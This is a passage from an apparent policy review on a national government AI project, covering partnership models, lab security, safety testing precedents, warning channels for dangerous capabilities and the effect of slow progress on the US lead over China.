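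A partnership would probably keep up with the frontier because the companies would carry on much as they do now, but for the same reason it might change very little. Operation Warp Speed is a good precedent for paying several companies and buying what works. However, it could rely on the FDA to judge the vaccines, and no agency has comparable experience judging frontier AI.

Forethought suggests an intermediate arrangement in which a central project does only the initial training and safety tests, then shares models slightly behind its best with companies that adapt and sell them. The government would not have to run a consumer service, but it would still have the most expensive part of the work.

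### Security and safety

A government lab could be worse than a company at building capable AI and still be better at protecting it. RAND defines five security levels, and Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third, which is supposed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Situational Awareness argues that only a state can provide what the top levels require, including strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for data centers.

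Governments have lost important secrets too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied it. In 2017 an unidentified group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and attackers used one of them in software that disrupted British hospitals. A state project would probably still be harder to steal from than today's companies, but its security would slow the research. Vetting takes months, many leading researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and some researchers would refuse to work under surveillance.

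The record on safety is mixed. NASA tested the Apollo spacecraft thoroughly, but its engineers accepted the cabin that caught fire. Half a century later, the agency didn't know enough about Starliner to question Boeing's work. In both cases, a team with no stake in the schedule might have caught the problem. A government lab could have such a team, and so could a company if regulators required it.

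Governments have sometimes been good at getting urgent warnings to their leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a message system the US government set up in 1959 to bring critical intelligence to the president. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. She proposes a similar channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, along with tests each time the lab increases its computing by a set amount. OpenAI's policy has been to test at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A warning system only helps if leaders can understand the warning and are willing to stop work, and neither was reliably true of those in charge of the FBI's Virtual Case File.

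### Would a slow lab be a safer one?

A slow government lab wouldn't delay dangerous AI systems if private companies kept working alongside it, though people who worry about AI might welcome one. The companies would build those systems first, and the government would have committed its money and experts to a lab that no longer mattered.

If the government lab replaced every American company, slow progress there would use up the country's lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and American progress slows by a quarter while Chinese progress continues as before. The lead would disappear in two years, or in one year if American progress slowed by half. It would last longer if Chinese labs advance partly by copying American ones, since they would have less to copy. But Forethought thinks a national project might prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal American models.

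An early delay can use up time that a lab will need later for safety work. Hadshar and Davidson think time for such work is especially valuable when AI is at roughly human level but not yet far beyond it. A lab with a six-month lead that loses four months to a contract dispute in its first year will have only two months left when it most needs to stop and run tests. Even a lab that kept its lead might not use it for safety work, because a government that had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically hard to pause.

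Slowness would be much less of a disadvantage if other countries agreed to slow down too. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to develop ways to check whether other countries comply with limits on AI, possibly using controls built into the chips, and to be ready to give up the race if it can't make AI safe in time.
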